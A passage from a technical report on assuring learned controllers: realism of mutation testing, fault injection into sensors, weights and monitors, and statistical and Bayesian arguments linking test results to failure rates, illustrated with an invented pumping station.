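| Expensive electricity | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Heavy demand | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Fire | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 2.0 |

The coupling strength is 0.8/1.0 = 0.80 because most nights that expose the mutant also expose the real fault. The overlap is only 0.8/2.0 = 0.40 because the real fault appears far more often on the night with a fire.

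Coupling strength can be misleading when the real fault is severe. If the fault made the controller fail on all four nights in every training run, the coupling strength would be 1 for any mutant the tests detect, but the overlap in this example would fall to 0.25. A high coupling strength is therefore weak evidence that a mutant resembles the real fault unless the overlap is also high.

### Retrained mutants come closer than altered weights

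For each real fault, the researchers took the median over all mutants of each kind. They applied the weight operators with default settings and again with a range of stronger ones. This table shows how often retrained mutants had the highest median of the three:

| Collection | Faults | Highest coupling strength | Highest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CleanML | 19 | 15 | 14 |
| DeepFD | 25 | 15 | 20 |
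| DeepLocalize | 18 | 8 | 13 |
| defect4ML | 24 | 18 | 17 |
| Total | 86 | 56 (65%) | 64 (74%) |

The researchers counted ties in favour of retrained mutants, which makes these totals somewhat generous. Their statistical comparison does not depend on that rule. Its effect size would be 1 if retrained mutants did better for every fault, and 0 if the advantages on each side balanced out:

| Retrained mutants compared with | Effect size, coupling strength | Effect size, overlap |
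|---|---|---|
| Weight mutants, default settings | 0.758 | 0.845 |
| Weight mutants, stronger settings | 0.467 | 0.623 |

All four differences are statistically significant, with p-values below 0.001. There was no significant difference between the two groups of weight mutants.

Retrained mutants are more realistic than weight mutants, but most are still not very realistic. The best operators had a median coupling strength of about 0.60. Median overlap ranged from about 0.15 to 0.25, depending on the operator, and stayed below 0.20 for weight operators. Some retrained mutants, however, matched a real fault almost perfectly.

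The ranking of operators depends on the measure. The three with the highest coupling strength:

- remove the validation set (data held back to monitor training);
- change the batch size (the number of examples processed per update);
- remove a layer's bias terms (constants added to its outputs).

Changing the dropout rate, the share of neurons switched off at random during training, gave the highest overlap. Changing the starting weights ranked near the top for coupling strength but last among the retrained operators for overlap. Among the weight operators, those that alter weights or neurons did better than those that add, remove or duplicate a layer. The best of the weight operators did almost as well as the weakest retrained operators.

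For seven faults, both measures were near zero. In one case, all the retrained mutants had perfect accuracy, while the network with the real fault was only about 60% accurate. The researchers recommend that, before mutation, testers check that the data and the measure of success can reveal differences. For the pump, this means confirming that the test nights are not so easy that nearly every controller passes.

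All the faults came from classifiers, and five training runs give only rough estimates of detection probability. The study supports using retrained mutants rather than altered weights, but it does not show how closely a mutant of the pump's controller would resemble a real mistake.

### Choosing operators by quality

In April 2026, Ahmed and Makedonski looked for a way to make fewer mutants without losing the useful ones. They measured realism by overlap and added a second quality, resistance:

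resistance = (1 − average detection probability) × (1 − average share of mutants detected by the same inputs)

The second average gives more weight to the inputs most likely to detect the mutant. A resistant mutant is therefore hard to detect, and the inputs that do detect it expose few others.

The difficulty of killing a mutant was largely independent of how closely it resembled a real fault. A team that keeps only the mutants that are hardest to kill could therefore discard many realistic ones.

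The researchers grouped similar operator settings into 123 families. Using the faults from CleanML, DeepFD and DeepLocalize, they kept the 51 families in which at least a quarter of the mutants were above the median for both resistance and realism. They then applied this selection to defect4ML, which they had not used to choose the families. This cut the number of mutants by 55.6%, from 4,939 to 2,194, while the median resistance and realism hardly changed.

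A random selection of the same size would probably also have left the medians about the same. Selecting by quality did modestly raise the share of mutants above both medians, from 22.1% to 26.6%, but the number of such mutants fell from about 1,090 to about 580.

The selection also excluded every mutant made by changing the number of training rounds, although that operator ranked among the more realistic ones in the December study. Stopping training too early is a plausible mistake for the pump's controller, so the applicant should keep the operator even if its mutants are easy to kill.

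### Predicting fault detection from a mutation score

*TEASMA* uses mutation scores to predict what share of a network's faults a test set will detect. It does not examine whether its mutants are realistic, according to *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*. The prediction can work even if no single mutant resembles a real fault, provided that test sets with higher mutation scores reliably detect more faults.

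Comparing artificial faults with real ones requires counting the real faults, and a neural network has no faulty lines of code to count. In an invented example, a learned pump controller fails on 40 nights in a large simulation, 30 with a fire and ten with very cheap electricity. The test set contains three of the fire nights and one of the cheap nights. The tests detect four of 40 faults (10%) if each failed night counts as one fault, but two of two (100%) if each group of similar nights does.

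An applicant who relies on such a prediction should define beforehand what counts as a fault, and should report the prediction's error on test sets held out from fitting. Even an accurate prediction covers only failures that occur in the available data.

### What is the program and what is the test?

Panichella and Liem (2021), in *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?*, question whether most mutation methods proposed for machine learning are really mutation testing. They compare training to test-driven development, in which programmers write the tests first and then revise the program until it passes. In this comparison, the training algorithm is the programmer, the network is the program, and the training examples are the tests. Deleting a tenth of the examples therefore changes the tests, but mutation testing is supposed to change only the program.

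On this view, only the weight operators clearly count as mutation testing. Panichella and Liem doubt that all of these are realistic, because a training algorithm would never duplicate a layer. They also question what "close to correct" means for a network. A perfect fit to the training data is undesirable, and even a perfect result on the test data does not guarantee the intended behaviour. It is also unclear what counts as a small mutation when retraining alone changes the network.

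The December 2025 results support their doubt about the weight operators, since those that duplicate or otherwise change whole layers resembled real faults least. But retrained mutants, which fit the classical definition less well, resembled real faults more closely, so an operator evidently does not have to fit that definition to be useful.

For the pump, the applicant can address the definition problem by stating what counts as the program and what counts as the test. The program is the records and the whole process that turns them into a controller. The tests are the 1,000 simulated nights, which mutation operators may not change. A kill then shows that the tests can detect a controller produced by a faulty training process.

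The objection is stronger when a tool uses the same data to make mutants and as the reference for its score, as DeepCrime does with its training data. If that data contains no fires, neither the mutants nor the reference tests can reveal that fires are missing.

Panichella and Liem also argue that the more interesting mistakes in collecting data are not small, and that nobody can recognise biased data from a single example. If all the station's records come from wet years, each record can be correct while the collection is misleading. They recommend higher-level acceptance testing for such problems instead of mutation testing.

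### Faults that operators represent poorly

The results for CleanML support this concern about data. Overlap stayed below 0.4 for its faults, and no mutant came close to a perfect match. Deleting examples or changing their labels does not reproduce the mixture of missing values, duplicates and inconsistencies found in real records. CleanML also has no definitive corrected data, so the researchers treated whichever cleaning method gave the best performance as the fix, which may explain part of the mismatch.

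Real faults also often combine several mistakes, whereas each mutant contains only one. Combined faults are common in both DeepFD and DeepLocalize. Retrained mutants did clearly better than weight mutants in DeepFD, but had the highest coupling strength for fewer than half the faults in DeepLocalize, so it is unclear how much the combination of mistakes matters.

For controllers trained by trial and error, the applicant has even less evidence that artificial faults represent real ones. The tool μPRL bases its mutation operators on a catalogue of real faults, but that alone does not show that its mutants fail in the same situations as those faults. A wrong reward or a missing input could cause very different failures from a slightly wrong training setting. An applicant with records of its own past mistakes could reintroduce them, retrain the controller and check whether the tests detect them.

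Situations missing from both the training data and the tests, such as a fire that nobody recorded, are harder still, because an operator can delete only data that exist. Realism studies cannot measure the problem either, because they select faults that the available test data can expose and calculate resemblance only on those data. In the worked example, the real fault did the most harm on the night of the fire. Removing that night from the tests would raise the overlap from 0.40 to 0.60 and make the mutant look more realistic.

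The applicant can examine one such gap by leaving all fires out of both the training data and the tests, then running the finished controller on nights with a fire. If the controller passes the tests but lets the tank run dry during a fire, the applicant has found a failure that no mutation score from those tests would have revealed. This method works only for situations somebody has already thought of.

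## Injecting faults into hardware, sensor inputs and monitors

Even a controller that has passed all its tests will at some point receive a wrong sensor reading or run on damaged memory. Engineers can inject such faults to estimate what share of them the protection handles, but most published campaigns on learned components don't set a pass mark.

### Running a campaign

1. List the types of fault and how often each occurs. For the level sensor in the invented pumping station, the list might contain a stuck reading, a slow drift and a signal outside the valid range.
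2. Choose where to inject them.
3. Draw the moment of injection and the operating conditions at random, in the proportions expected in use.
4. Run each case with the protection switched off and again with it on. Add some runs without a fault.
5. Check that the fault really took effect, and classify the outcome.
6. Calculate the coverage and a lower confidence bound for it.

*TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of injecting hardware faults. Exposing the real chip to radiation is highly realistic but expensive and hard to repeat. Changing values in software is less accurate, but engineers can do it before the final hardware exists.

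Farooqui and Sangchoolie (2023) point out in *Towards Formal Fault Injection for Safety Assessment of Automated Systems* that trying every fault at every moment is impractical. They wanted to narrow down the faults for two simulated cars using mathematical models, but their attempts to learn such a model from the simulator often did not finish. Most campaigns therefore rely on a sample.

These are the outcomes of 1,000 injections in an invented campaign:

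| Outcome | Example from the pumping station | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | The reading sticks at 3.0 metres while the water stays at 3.0 metres | 450 |
| Safe | The pump runs too fast for an hour, but the level stays within its limits | 150 |
| Detected | The trip cuts the power before the tank overflows | 380 |
| Dangerous and undetected | The tank overflows or runs dry | 20 |

If the trip acts too late, the run belongs in the last row. With the protection switched off, 400 of the faults were dangerous. The protection caught 380 of them, so its coverage is 95%.

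An engineer could also count all 980 harmless runs as successes and report 98%. Both figures give the same failure rate if the engineer multiplies the rate of all faults by 2% and the rate of dangerous faults by 5%. Multiplying the rate of dangerous faults by 2% would understate the failure rate by a factor of 2.5.

### How many injections are enough

If the protection catches every dangerous fault in the sample, the calculation is the same as for the 29 faulty controllers. With a true coverage of only 99%, it would catch 299 faults in a row with probability 0.99²⁹⁹, which is just below 5%. So 299 injections without a miss support a claim of at least 99% coverage with 95% confidence. In general:

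number of injections ≥ ln(1 − confidence) / ln(coverage)

| Coverage claimed, with 95% confidence | Injections needed with no miss | Injections needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Only faults that would be dangerous without the protection count towards these numbers. In the invented campaign, 40% of the faults were dangerous, so reaching 299 dangerous faults would take about 750 injections. The applicant again has to set the plan in advance, because continuing from 299 to 473 after a miss would reduce the confidence below 95%.

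The formula assumes independent random cases. If a simulator always gives the same result for the same settings, injecting the same fault at the same moment 299 times counts as only one case.

When there are misses, the lower bound can be well below the measured coverage. For the stuck sensor in the first section, with 95 safe cases out of 100, the lower bound at 95% confidence is just under 90%. This supports a claim of one dangerous failure in about 98 years, rather than the estimated one in 200.

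### Weighting by how often faults occur

In another invented campaign, engineers inject each type of sensor fault 300 times. All of these faults would be dangerous without protection.

| Fault | Share of real faults | Caught | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal outside the valid range | 10% | 300 of 300 | 100% |
| Stuck reading | 30% | 297 of 300 | 99% |
| Slow drift | 60% | 240 of 300 | 80% |

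The protection caught 837 of 900 injected faults, or 93%. But it caught only 80% of drift faults, and drift makes up 60% of faults in use. Weighted by how often each fault type occurs, coverage is 0.1 × 100% + 0.3 × 99% + 0.6 × 80%, or 87.7%, which falls in the low band of IEC 61508 instead of the medium one. If drift made up 10% of faults and out-of-range signals 60%, the same test results would give 97.7%.

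The sample sizes in the previous table apply directly if the engineers draw the fault types at random in proportion to their rates. Injecting each type equally often gives more information about rare faults, but the engineers then need to weight both the estimate and its confidence bound by the rates. Either way, the result is no more reliable than the maintenance records or supplier data used to estimate the rates.

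### A learned battery gauge

In *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) injected sensor faults into a neural network that estimates how much charge is left in a car battery. The network bases each estimate on 300 successive readings of voltage, current and temperature. If the estimate is too low, the battery may overcharge and overheat, and in the worst case release gas into the passenger compartment.

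The design includes a conventional monitor that checks voltage and temperature and can block the network's estimate. ISO 26262 applies to the whole vehicle function, the monitor and any conventional processing of the inputs, while ISO/PAS 8800 applies to the AI system and its trained network.

Skoglund and colleagues note that this division still leaves some safety requirements with the network unless the monitor can respond to every way the network can fail. They went through the sensor faults listed in ISO 26262 and assigned several concerns to the network, including stuck or oscillating estimates and inputs outside the valid range.

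The experiment used a network that other researchers had already trained. Each run held one bit of one input at 0 or 1 throughout a battery discharge. Testing both values for 62 of the 64 bits in each of the three inputs gave 372 combinations. The experiment then compared the network's estimates with those from undisturbed data.

Faults in the voltage caused the largest errors, followed by faults in the current and then the temperature. A few bits caused most of the harm because computers store these values as floating-point numbers, with a sign, an exponent and a series of digits. Changing the exponent can multiply a value many times over, while changing the last digits has little effect.

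The fault's effect also depended on when it occurred. The program scales all inputs to between 0 and 1. For values from 0.5 to 1, the eleventh bit is already 1, so sticking at 1 has no effect. For values between 0.25 and 0.5, the bit is 0, and sticking at 1 multiplies the value by four, so a scaled voltage of 0.4 becomes 1.6. This fault therefore caused large errors only once the charge had fallen below about 44%, and it would have seemed harmless in tests on a nearly full battery.

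The size of the input error alone was not enough to predict the harm. Bits stuck at 0 distorted the temperature data more than they distorted the other inputs, yet faults in the temperature data affected the estimates least.

Skoglund and colleagues set no pass threshold, and their results would not be enough to apply one:

- They measured the size of the deviation but not its direction, although the main hazard comes from estimates that are too low.
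- They left out the first two bits because the resulting numbers could be large enough to trigger errors in the program. For a safety assessment, a crash is also an outcome to classify.
- They left the evaluation of the monitor to future work, so there is no coverage figure.

The monitor also relies on voltage, the input whose faults did the most harm. If it shares a voltage sensor with the network, one fault could give both a wrong reading, as with the shared level sensor in the pumping station.

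To turn this experiment into acceptance evidence, an applicant would have to decide how large an underestimate is tolerable, connect the monitor, and count the dangerous cases it misses. The applicant would also need data from charging cycles, since the existing data cover only discharges.

### Bit flips in weights and activations

Radiation or electrical noise can also flip a bit inside the network, either in a weight or in an activation (one of the intermediate values the network computes). Many networks store these as 32-bit numbers. This is what a single flip does to a weight of 0.5:

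| Bit that flips | New value |
|---|---|
| Last digit | 0.50000006 |
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Highest exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

Bit flips in the exponent have the largest effect, as with the battery gauge. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) cites earlier work in which flipping one of the most significant bits of the weights could make a network's output almost random.

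The effect of a bit flip also depends on the original value. Flipping the highest exponent bit shrinks a weight of 3.0 to practically zero and turns an activation of 1.5 into "not a number", a special value for invalid results. If this value reached the three-line speed limiter from the first section, the comparison `speed > 100` would be false and the limiter would pass the invalid value on to the pump.

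TensorFI and PyTorchFI, two older tools, inject such faults into networks built with the TensorFlow and PyTorch libraries. BinFI, from 2019, uses a form of binary search to find the critical bits. This works because if flipping one bit does harm, flipping a higher-order bit in the same number usually does too.

Bires and colleagues reduce the number of injections by grouping values that react similarly to a flip. They inject more faults into groups that are common or hard to predict, and then weight each result:

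failure rate = sum over all groups of (share of values in the group × failure rate in the group)

For a small image classifier, the researchers could check their results against an exhaustive campaign of about 9.4 million injections. Their method needed 34,934 injections and 28 minutes, while an earlier statistical method needed 740,354 injections and more than seven hours. Both methods had average errors within 1 percentage point. On a larger classifier, the two methods at first gave somewhat different failure rates, but the results matched once they applied the same weighting to the earlier method.

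An applicant should check the error margin before adopting such a method. An error of 1 percentage point is small enough to compare layers of a network but too large to distinguish 99% coverage from 99.9%. Bires and colleagues count every changed classification as a failure, whether or not it would be dangerous. They assume that only one bit flips at a time and say they did not set out to test how realistic this is.

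Other studies choose their faults differently. *RAPID-DNN* (2026) gives every weight or activation the same chance of a bit flip, so several can change in one run. *Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI* (2025) identifies the weights that contribute most to the output. Flipping bits in those weights reduced an image classifier's accuracy more than flipping bits in weights chosen by two other methods. Targeted faults are useful for deciding which weights to protect, but they do not belong in a random sample for estimating coverage, because they would make the network look more fragile than it is in normal use.

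For the pump, faults in weights and faults in activations need separate figures. A flipped activation affects one calculation, so the pump runs at the wrong speed for a minute and the level changes by a few centimetres at most. A flipped weight in memory affects every later calculation until someone reloads the network, and the tank can empty in that time.

### Closed-loop campaigns in driving and robotics

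Whether a wrong output is dangerous often depends on what happens next, so some campaigns run the controller in a closed loop with a simulator. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) cites AVFI (2018) and Kayotee (2019), two early tools for self-driving cars. DriveFI (2019) used a probabilistic model to look for faults likely to be dangerous instead of injecting them purely at random.

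*Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (extended version)* (2026) applies similar methods to OpenPilot, a driver assistance system on the market, by connecting its neural network to the driving simulator CARLA. Each run lasts 60 seconds in steps of about 10 milliseconds, and the software records collisions and lane departures. The method searches for the most harmful bits to flip and the most harmful moments to flip them, so its results would describe bad cases rather than the average.

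*FaultGene* (2026) uses a specially trained language model to write sensor-fault tests for the same simulator. For a network that steers directly from camera images, 94% of the generated tests compiled and 90% ran. A language model without that training reached 71% and 74%. These percentages measure how usable the tests are, not how safe the car is.

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EAST*, report safety outcomes for two learned controllers that operate simulated robot arms in six tasks. They injected eight kinds of fault, each in 200 runs. Every run had a matching control, in which the injection changed nothing, and an exact replay.

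| Injected fault | Runs with a safety violation, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Wrong timing when one arm hands an object to the other | 200 |
| Target hidden from the camera | 85 |
| Gripper command changed | 76 |
| Object moved | 68 |
| Friction changed | 68 |
| Arm commands delayed | 68 |
| Target missing from the instruction | 67 |
| Roles swapped in the instruction | 67 |

Overall, 699 of the 1,600 runs (44%) violated a safety requirement. This percentage depends on giving each fault the same number of runs. Without the handover fault, it would be 499 of 1,400, or 36%. Nobody knows how often these faults would occur in a real robot, so neither figure estimates the robot's probability of failure.

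The result also depends on which runs are counted. In 370 runs, the injected change took effect but did not create the intended hazard. The robots stayed safe in 56% of runs when these are included, but in only 43% of the 1,230 runs in which the hazard arose.

Five very different faults each led to 67 or 68 violations, so the task and the controller may have influenced the outcome more than the fault did. Tian and colleagues report that no control run produced a false safety finding, meaning a violation attributed to a fault that had no effect. An assessor should still ask whether any unsafe behaviour occurred in the control runs.

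In a separate comparison, 82 of 515 valid runs completed the task despite a safety violation. In one of them, the researchers changed the instruction from putting a container on a plate to putting the plate on the container. The robot first released an object in the wrong place, which counted as a violation, and later completed the original task. This run would have counted as a success if only the final result had been recorded. The pump could similarly let the tank run dry overnight and refill it by morning.

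### What a monitor can check

Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the consultancy produced for the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation, describes three kinds of monitor:

- An environment monitor checks that the inputs are within the range for which the AI was designed. This is easy for a water level but may be infeasible for the lighting in a photograph. Adelard advises against relying heavily on monitors to recognise inputs unlike the training data.
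- A health monitor checks the AI's internal state, for example a confidence value that the network produces with each output. Adelard warns against treating such values as probabilities or using them in reliability calculations.
- A behaviour monitor checks the outputs against limits known to be safe. Narrow limits are easier to check, but they give up some of the benefit of using AI.

Each kind of monitor needs its own faults. Engineers can test an environment monitor with wrong sensor readings, a health monitor with bit flips, and a behaviour monitor with wrong outputs. A health monitor is the hardest to rely on, because the same fault can corrupt both the network's output and its confidence value.

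Adelard also distinguishes between the region where a system is safe and the region where the AI is effective. Normal operation should lie within both. In the pumping station, a level of 3 metres is safe, but if a fire breaks out and the training data contain no fires, the network may no longer be effective. A monitor that checks only the level would not detect a problem until the tank was nearly empty.

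After detecting a problem, the monitor must hand control to something else. Adelard considers it unlikely that a conventional system could usually do the AI's task, since there would then be little reason to use AI, and expects a person to take over. The pump is an easier case because a pair of level switches could keep the tank filled, though at a higher electricity cost.

### Feeding a monitor wrong outputs

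A good controller seldom gives its monitor anything to do, so ordinary tests reveal little about the monitor. Nica, Pill and Wotawa, in *Testing Diagnostics Components Supervising Functional Safety Requirements*, proposed a solution in 2015:

1. Take the inputs from the existing tests of the control software.
2. Make mutants of that software from an agreed list of faults.
3. Run every mutant on every input, with the monitor connected.
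4. Check only whether the system met its safety requirements. The monitor fails if there is a single violation.

If the applicant cannot change the control software, it can alter the output signals instead. Running the same tests on the unmodified software shows whether the monitor interferes with normal operation. The proposal included no experiments and was limited to one fault at a time.

Equivalent mutants cause less trouble when testing a monitor than in ordinary mutation testing. The monitor is supposed to make every mutant behave safely, so Nica and colleagues see no need to identify the equivalent ones. That is reasonable for a pass/fail verdict, but a coverage percentage would count harmless mutants as successes even though the monitor did nothing, so the applicant should leave them out of it.

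*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) generates wrong outputs without mutants. It records a driving network's actions on an empty road and replays them when there is an obstacle, as if the network had failed to see it. Every safety mechanism then has to handle the same mistake, which makes comparisons fair. It also checks whether the car brakes unnecessarily, which is essential because a monitor that always stops the car would catch every fault.

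For the pumping station, the wrong outputs could include:

- the pump stuck at full speed or switched off;
- a speed that was right an hour ago;
- switching on and off every minute;
- the outputs of faulty controllers, such as the 29 trained with 15% of the data missing.

The last group probably resembles real mistakes better than random speeds would. If the monitor handles all 29 controllers, the result supports a claim of 90% coverage of controllers with that fault. Running each controller on 1,000 nights gives 29,000 runs but only 29 independent examples of faulty training. The applicant would have to train 299 controllers to claim 99%.

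For overflow, the applicant can test the worst case instead of sampling the network's mistakes. The worst the pump can do is run at full speed, so if the trip stops it in time at full speed and the lowest possible demand, it will do so at any other speed. Adelard makes a similar point about systems that are safe for every possible output, but expects this to be feasible only for simple outputs or where physical limits apply. The worst-case test covers every mistake the network could make, but the trip's own switch and relay can still fail.

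When the applicant has to sample, the measured coverage holds only for the faults on the list. Nica and colleagues define a correct monitor relative to a stated set of faults. Suppose the list includes 90% of the faults that occur in use, weighted by frequency, and the monitor catches 99% of those. Its true coverage is then between 89.1%, if it catches none of the other faults, and 99.1%, if it catches them all. More injections from the same list cannot narrow this range. The applicant has to look for missing faults in maintenance records and incident reports, and repeat the campaign whenever a new one turns up.

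## From test scores to a probability of failure

Mutation scores and coverage figures are proportions, whereas a safety integrity level (SIL) limits dangerous failures per hour or per demand. A badly trained network has no known fault rate to combine with these proportions, so the applicant must find another way to determine how often the network will encounter situations in which it fails.

### Counting the faults that remain

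Fault seeding, which IEC 61508 calls error seeding, is an early attempt to estimate how many faults the tests have missed. Harlan Mills of IBM described it in 1972. If the tests find 80 of 100 seeded faults and 20 real ones, the estimate is 20/0.8, or 25 real faults, of which five remain. This assumes that real faults are as easy to find as seeded ones. If the tests find only 40% of real faults, the same results would mean that there were 50 and that 30 remain.

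Even a correct count is not a failure rate, because some faults cause failures far more often than others. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reproduce data from an experiment in which programmers removed the faults from a program one by one:

| Faults removed | Probability of failure per input |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 |
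| 2 | 0.107 |
| 3 | 0.0026 |
| 4 | 0.0021 |
| 5 | 0.0012 |
| 6 | 0.00077 |

Removing the third fault made failures 41 times rarer, while removing the fourth reduced them by only 19%.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. A program with five remaining faults of this kind would fail about once in 1,000 years, while a program with five faults that each cause a failure once a month would fail 60 times a year.

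Predictions from other development measures have also done poorly. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that gives no guidance on predicting reliability from measures such as the defect detection rate, because the available methods had not produced trustworthy results.

### Measuring the failure rate directly

Operational testing, also called statistical testing, draws test cases at random from an operational profile, which lists how often each demand occurs in real use. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) explains that the share of these tests that end in dangerous failure estimates the probability of failure on demand.

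For a function that acts on demand, the arithmetic is the same as for coverage. If 2,995 independent demands produce no failure, they support a claim of at most one failure in 1,000, with 95% confidence. For a continuous function with a constant failure rate, the formula is:

failure-free hours needed = ln(20) / failure rate ≈ 3 / failure rate

To support a claim of at most one failure per million hours, the upper limit for SIL 2, a test must run for about 3 million hours (342 years) without a failure. A test planned to allow for one failure takes about 4.7 million hours if that failure occurs.

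Simulation can make this feasible for a slow system. In the invented pumping station, the network sets the speed 180 million times in 3 million hours (125,000 days). At a tenth of a second per decision, the test would take 208 days on one computer or about two days on 100. Butler and Finelli accept that engineers can measure very low failure rates in a system that rarely receives inputs, if they can test it much faster than real time. But Butler and Finelli warn that slow systems usually take longer to process each input, and that judging the outputs also takes time.

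The 125,000 days must be independent draws from realistic conditions. Replaying one recorded year 342 times would provide only 365 different days. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) also require a sound oracle and consider such testing feasible for failure probabilities down to about one in 10,000 demands. A fast simulator can run enough tests to support lower probabilities, but its results depend on how well it reproduces the real pipes, weather and fires.

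A test that allows no failures also rejects many acceptable components. If the limit is one failure in 1,000 demands and the true probability is half that, the component has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 demands without a failure. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) considers the same situation for AI systems and limits both the risk of accepting a bad system and the risk of rejecting a good one. With both risks at 5%, the test needs about 31,400 demands and allows 22 failures. An applicant who plans for 2,995 demands is therefore assuming that the component is much better than required.

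### Where testing runs out

Butler and Finelli consider a system that may fail with a probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. Testing one copy would take an average of 1.14 million years to produce a single failure, and testing 10,000 copies would take 114 years. For SIL 4 in continuous operation, demonstrating even the highest failure rate allowed, 10⁻⁸ per hour, takes 300 million failure-free hours, or about 34,000 years.

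Repairing faults found during testing does not close the gap. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so each later repair removes a fault that would have caused failures less often.

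Littlewood and Strigini also give a simple rule for an observer who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate:

probability of another t hours without failure = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Here t₀ is the failure-free time so far. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours is 50%, and the chance of another million is 0.1%. Anyone who wants to claim more must have strong reasons to believe in the system before the test begins.

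These results concern extreme requirements. Butler and Finelli class failure rates between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁷ per hour as moderate, so the SIL 2 limit is outside the range they consider hopeless to measure. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in every case. A small network that controls a slow pump is a good candidate for quantification.

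### What retraining does to the evidence

Suppose 50 stations use the same trained instance for a year without a failure. Their combined 438,000 hours of operation support a claim of one failure in about 146,000 hours. The company then retrains the network on the new records. All its weights may change, and the 438,000 hours were recorded with an instance that no longer runs any pump.

Littlewood and Strigini discuss the related problem of repairing a program. A bad repair can increase the failure rate by any amount, and they see no way to regain confidence except through a long period of operation in which the repair causes no failure. Retraining can change behaviour in far more places than repairing a single line can.

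The old instances do provide some evidence about the training process. If n earlier products all met their target, and the assessor had no prior opinion of the process, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that the next one will also meet it at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successful instances, that is 11/12, or about 92%, which leaves an 8% chance that the new instance misses the target even if all ten earlier ones have been shown to meet it.

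The applicant can either avoid the problem by fixing the weights or repeat the statistical test for every new instance. A repeated test should use newly drawn days, because the developers may have adjusted the training after seeing failures on the old ones.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference lets an assessor use evidence other than test results. The assessor starts with a prior, which gives the probability of each possible failure rate before testing, and updates it with the test results to obtain the posterior.

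Few assessors have beliefs detailed enough for a complete prior. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) warns that treating all values as equally likely can be dangerously optimistic when failures are rare or absent. Conservative Bayesian inference, introduced in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011), needs only a few probabilities, such as 90% confidence that the software fails at most once in 10,000 demands. Many priors fit such a statement, and the method uses the one that gives the worst result.

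*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows how much the required testing depends on assumptions about the prior. With a uniform prior, which treats every failure probability as equally likely, it takes 4,602 failure-free demands to reach a posterior probability of about 99% that the software will handle its next 46 demands correctly. Salako and Muhammad then keep only the probability that this prior assigns to each of three ranges of failure probability, divided at 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, and assume the worst within each range. This raises the requirement to 46,861 demands. If one demand fails, the totals are 9,229 with the uniform prior and 52,320 with the worst-case assumptions.

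The totals with a failure follow a rule that Littlewood and Wright proposed in 1997. After a failure and a repair, the assessor counts the failure along with all the earlier successes and assumes that the repair has not changed the reliability. This is more cautious than ignoring the failure and restarting the count, but it doesn't cover a repair that makes the software less reliable.

In 2013, Strigini and Povyakalo examined the case where the assessor gives a probability that the software has no faults and says nothing more about its reliability. Salako and Muhammad point out that a single observed failure then reduces the reliability the assessor can guarantee to zero. The failure rules out perfection, and the assessor has stated no other belief that rules out software that fails almost every time. For a network that everyone expects to fail occasionally, a claim about a very low failure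 probability is a better starting point than a claim of perfection.

The method also needs a correct model of the tests. Salako and Muhammad assume independent demands, but they report from related work that small departures from independence can have a significant effect. If the pump's network performs poorly in dry weather, failures on successive dry days will not be independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) cites work on autonomous vehicles that identified circumstances in which road testing cannot demonstrate the required safety.

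### What a mutation score would have to justify

In an invented example, the assessor will accept the pump's network if there is a 95% probability that it fails on at most one day in 1,000. Before the statistical test, the assessor believes with probability θ that it fails on at most one day in 10,000, and has no further opinion. In the worst case that fits these beliefs, the network fails on exactly one day in 10,000 with probability θ, and otherwise on just over one day in 1,000. After k failure-free days:

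probability that the network is acceptable = θ × 0.9999ᵏ / (θ × 0.9999ᵏ + (1 − θ) × 0.999ᵏ)

With θ = 90%, the assessor needs 830 failure-free days. Classical statistical testing needs 2,995 for a comparable claim, so the prior belief would save 2,165 days of testing.

Mutation testing could help justify the 90%. Suppose half of all training runs produce a good controller, which fails on at most one day in 10,000, and half produce a bad one, which fails on more than one day in 1,000. The acceptance tests reject 90% of the bad controllers and 10% of the good ones. Out of 100 controllers, 45 good and 5 bad ones pass, so a controller that passes has a 45/50, or 90%, probability of being good.

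But the applicant has measured the rejection rate on mutants, and real bad controllers may be harder to detect. This is how the result changes:

| Bad controllers that the tests reject | Probability that a controller that passes is good | Failure-free days needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 830 |
| 70% | 75% | 2,050 |
| 50% | 64% | 2,618 |
| 10% | 50% | 3,270 |

If the tests reject only half of the real bad controllers, most of the saving disappears. In the last row, they reject good and bad controllers equally often, and the worst-case calculation requires more days than testing without a prior.

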